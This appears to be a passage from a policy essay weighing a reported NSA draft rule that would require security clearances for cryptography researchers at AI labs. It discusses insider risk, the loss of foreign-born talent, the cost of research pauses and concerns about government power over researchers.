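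Requiring clearances would have done less. The requirement would have shut him out of some projects because he was a foreign national, but he could still have walked into a conference room. A clearance also doesn't guarantee loyalty. The Navy spies Jonathan Pollard and Jerry Whitworth both held clearances.

Sharing threat information is a good reason to clear the people who defend a lab's networks and staff, but a poor reason to clear hundreds of researchers, most of whom can follow security instructions without knowing which foreign service is behind an attack. It supports Anthropic's 2025 request for faster clearance processing better than it supports a rule making clearances compulsory.

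### Lost talent and slower research

The United States depends heavily on foreign-born researchers, and strict rules could drive them away. Just Security cites figures from MacroPolo, a research group that tracks AI talent, showing that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, and that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers work at US institutions. China recruits such researchers through programs like Qiming. If American labs stop hiring them or give them only minor work, some will go to competitors.

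Supporters of vetting can answer that a graduated system would barely affect most foreign employees. That is a fair defense of the plan Khawam and Schnabel describe, but not of the NSA's draft clearance rule, which would exclude foreign cryptographers who lacked an exemption, whatever a check of their contacts showed.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, thinks the NSA's effort will fail because foreign AI companies will do the research that Americans cannot. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry leaders and other independent experts also insist the controls would hurt national security.

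A short pause can be useful even though Soghoian is probably right that the United States cannot keep such discoveries to itself for long. Google and Mozilla have sped up their moves to newer forms of encryption, and each month before attackers learn of a weakness gives more organizations time to do the same. But the benefit shrinks as the pause goes on. The pause has already set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one of Reuters' sources, and its researchers could have spent that time looking for other weaknesses that need fixing. These effects support a pause with an end date better than a permanent clearance rule.

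### More government power over researchers

People disagree about whether the NSA should have this role. VandeHei called the agency's approach "smart, proactive thinking" and said that no other federal agency has the skills and staff to test top models and handle an encryption crisis. He also compared the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI under civilian oversight, told Nolan that AI governance should be in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

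The NSA's expertise is a good reason for labs to consult it, but it does not settle who should decide which researchers may work. Control over that decision would give the government more power over cryptographers than it has over other cleared staff. An engineer who loses her clearance today can often move to work on her lab's commercial products. Under the draft rule, a cryptographer who lost hers might be unable to work on sensitive cryptography at any AI company the rule covered, even if she had never worked on a government contract.

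Courts would rarely review the reasons for a clearance decision. In 2025, the government suspended clearances at SentinelOne because of one executive's past. A cryptographer who wanted to criticize how the NSA handled a weakness would have to consider that risk. Congress could reduce it by limiting the rule to a few kinds of code-breaking, giving the rule an expiry date and letting an independent body hear appeals. The reported draft is not known to include any of these measures.
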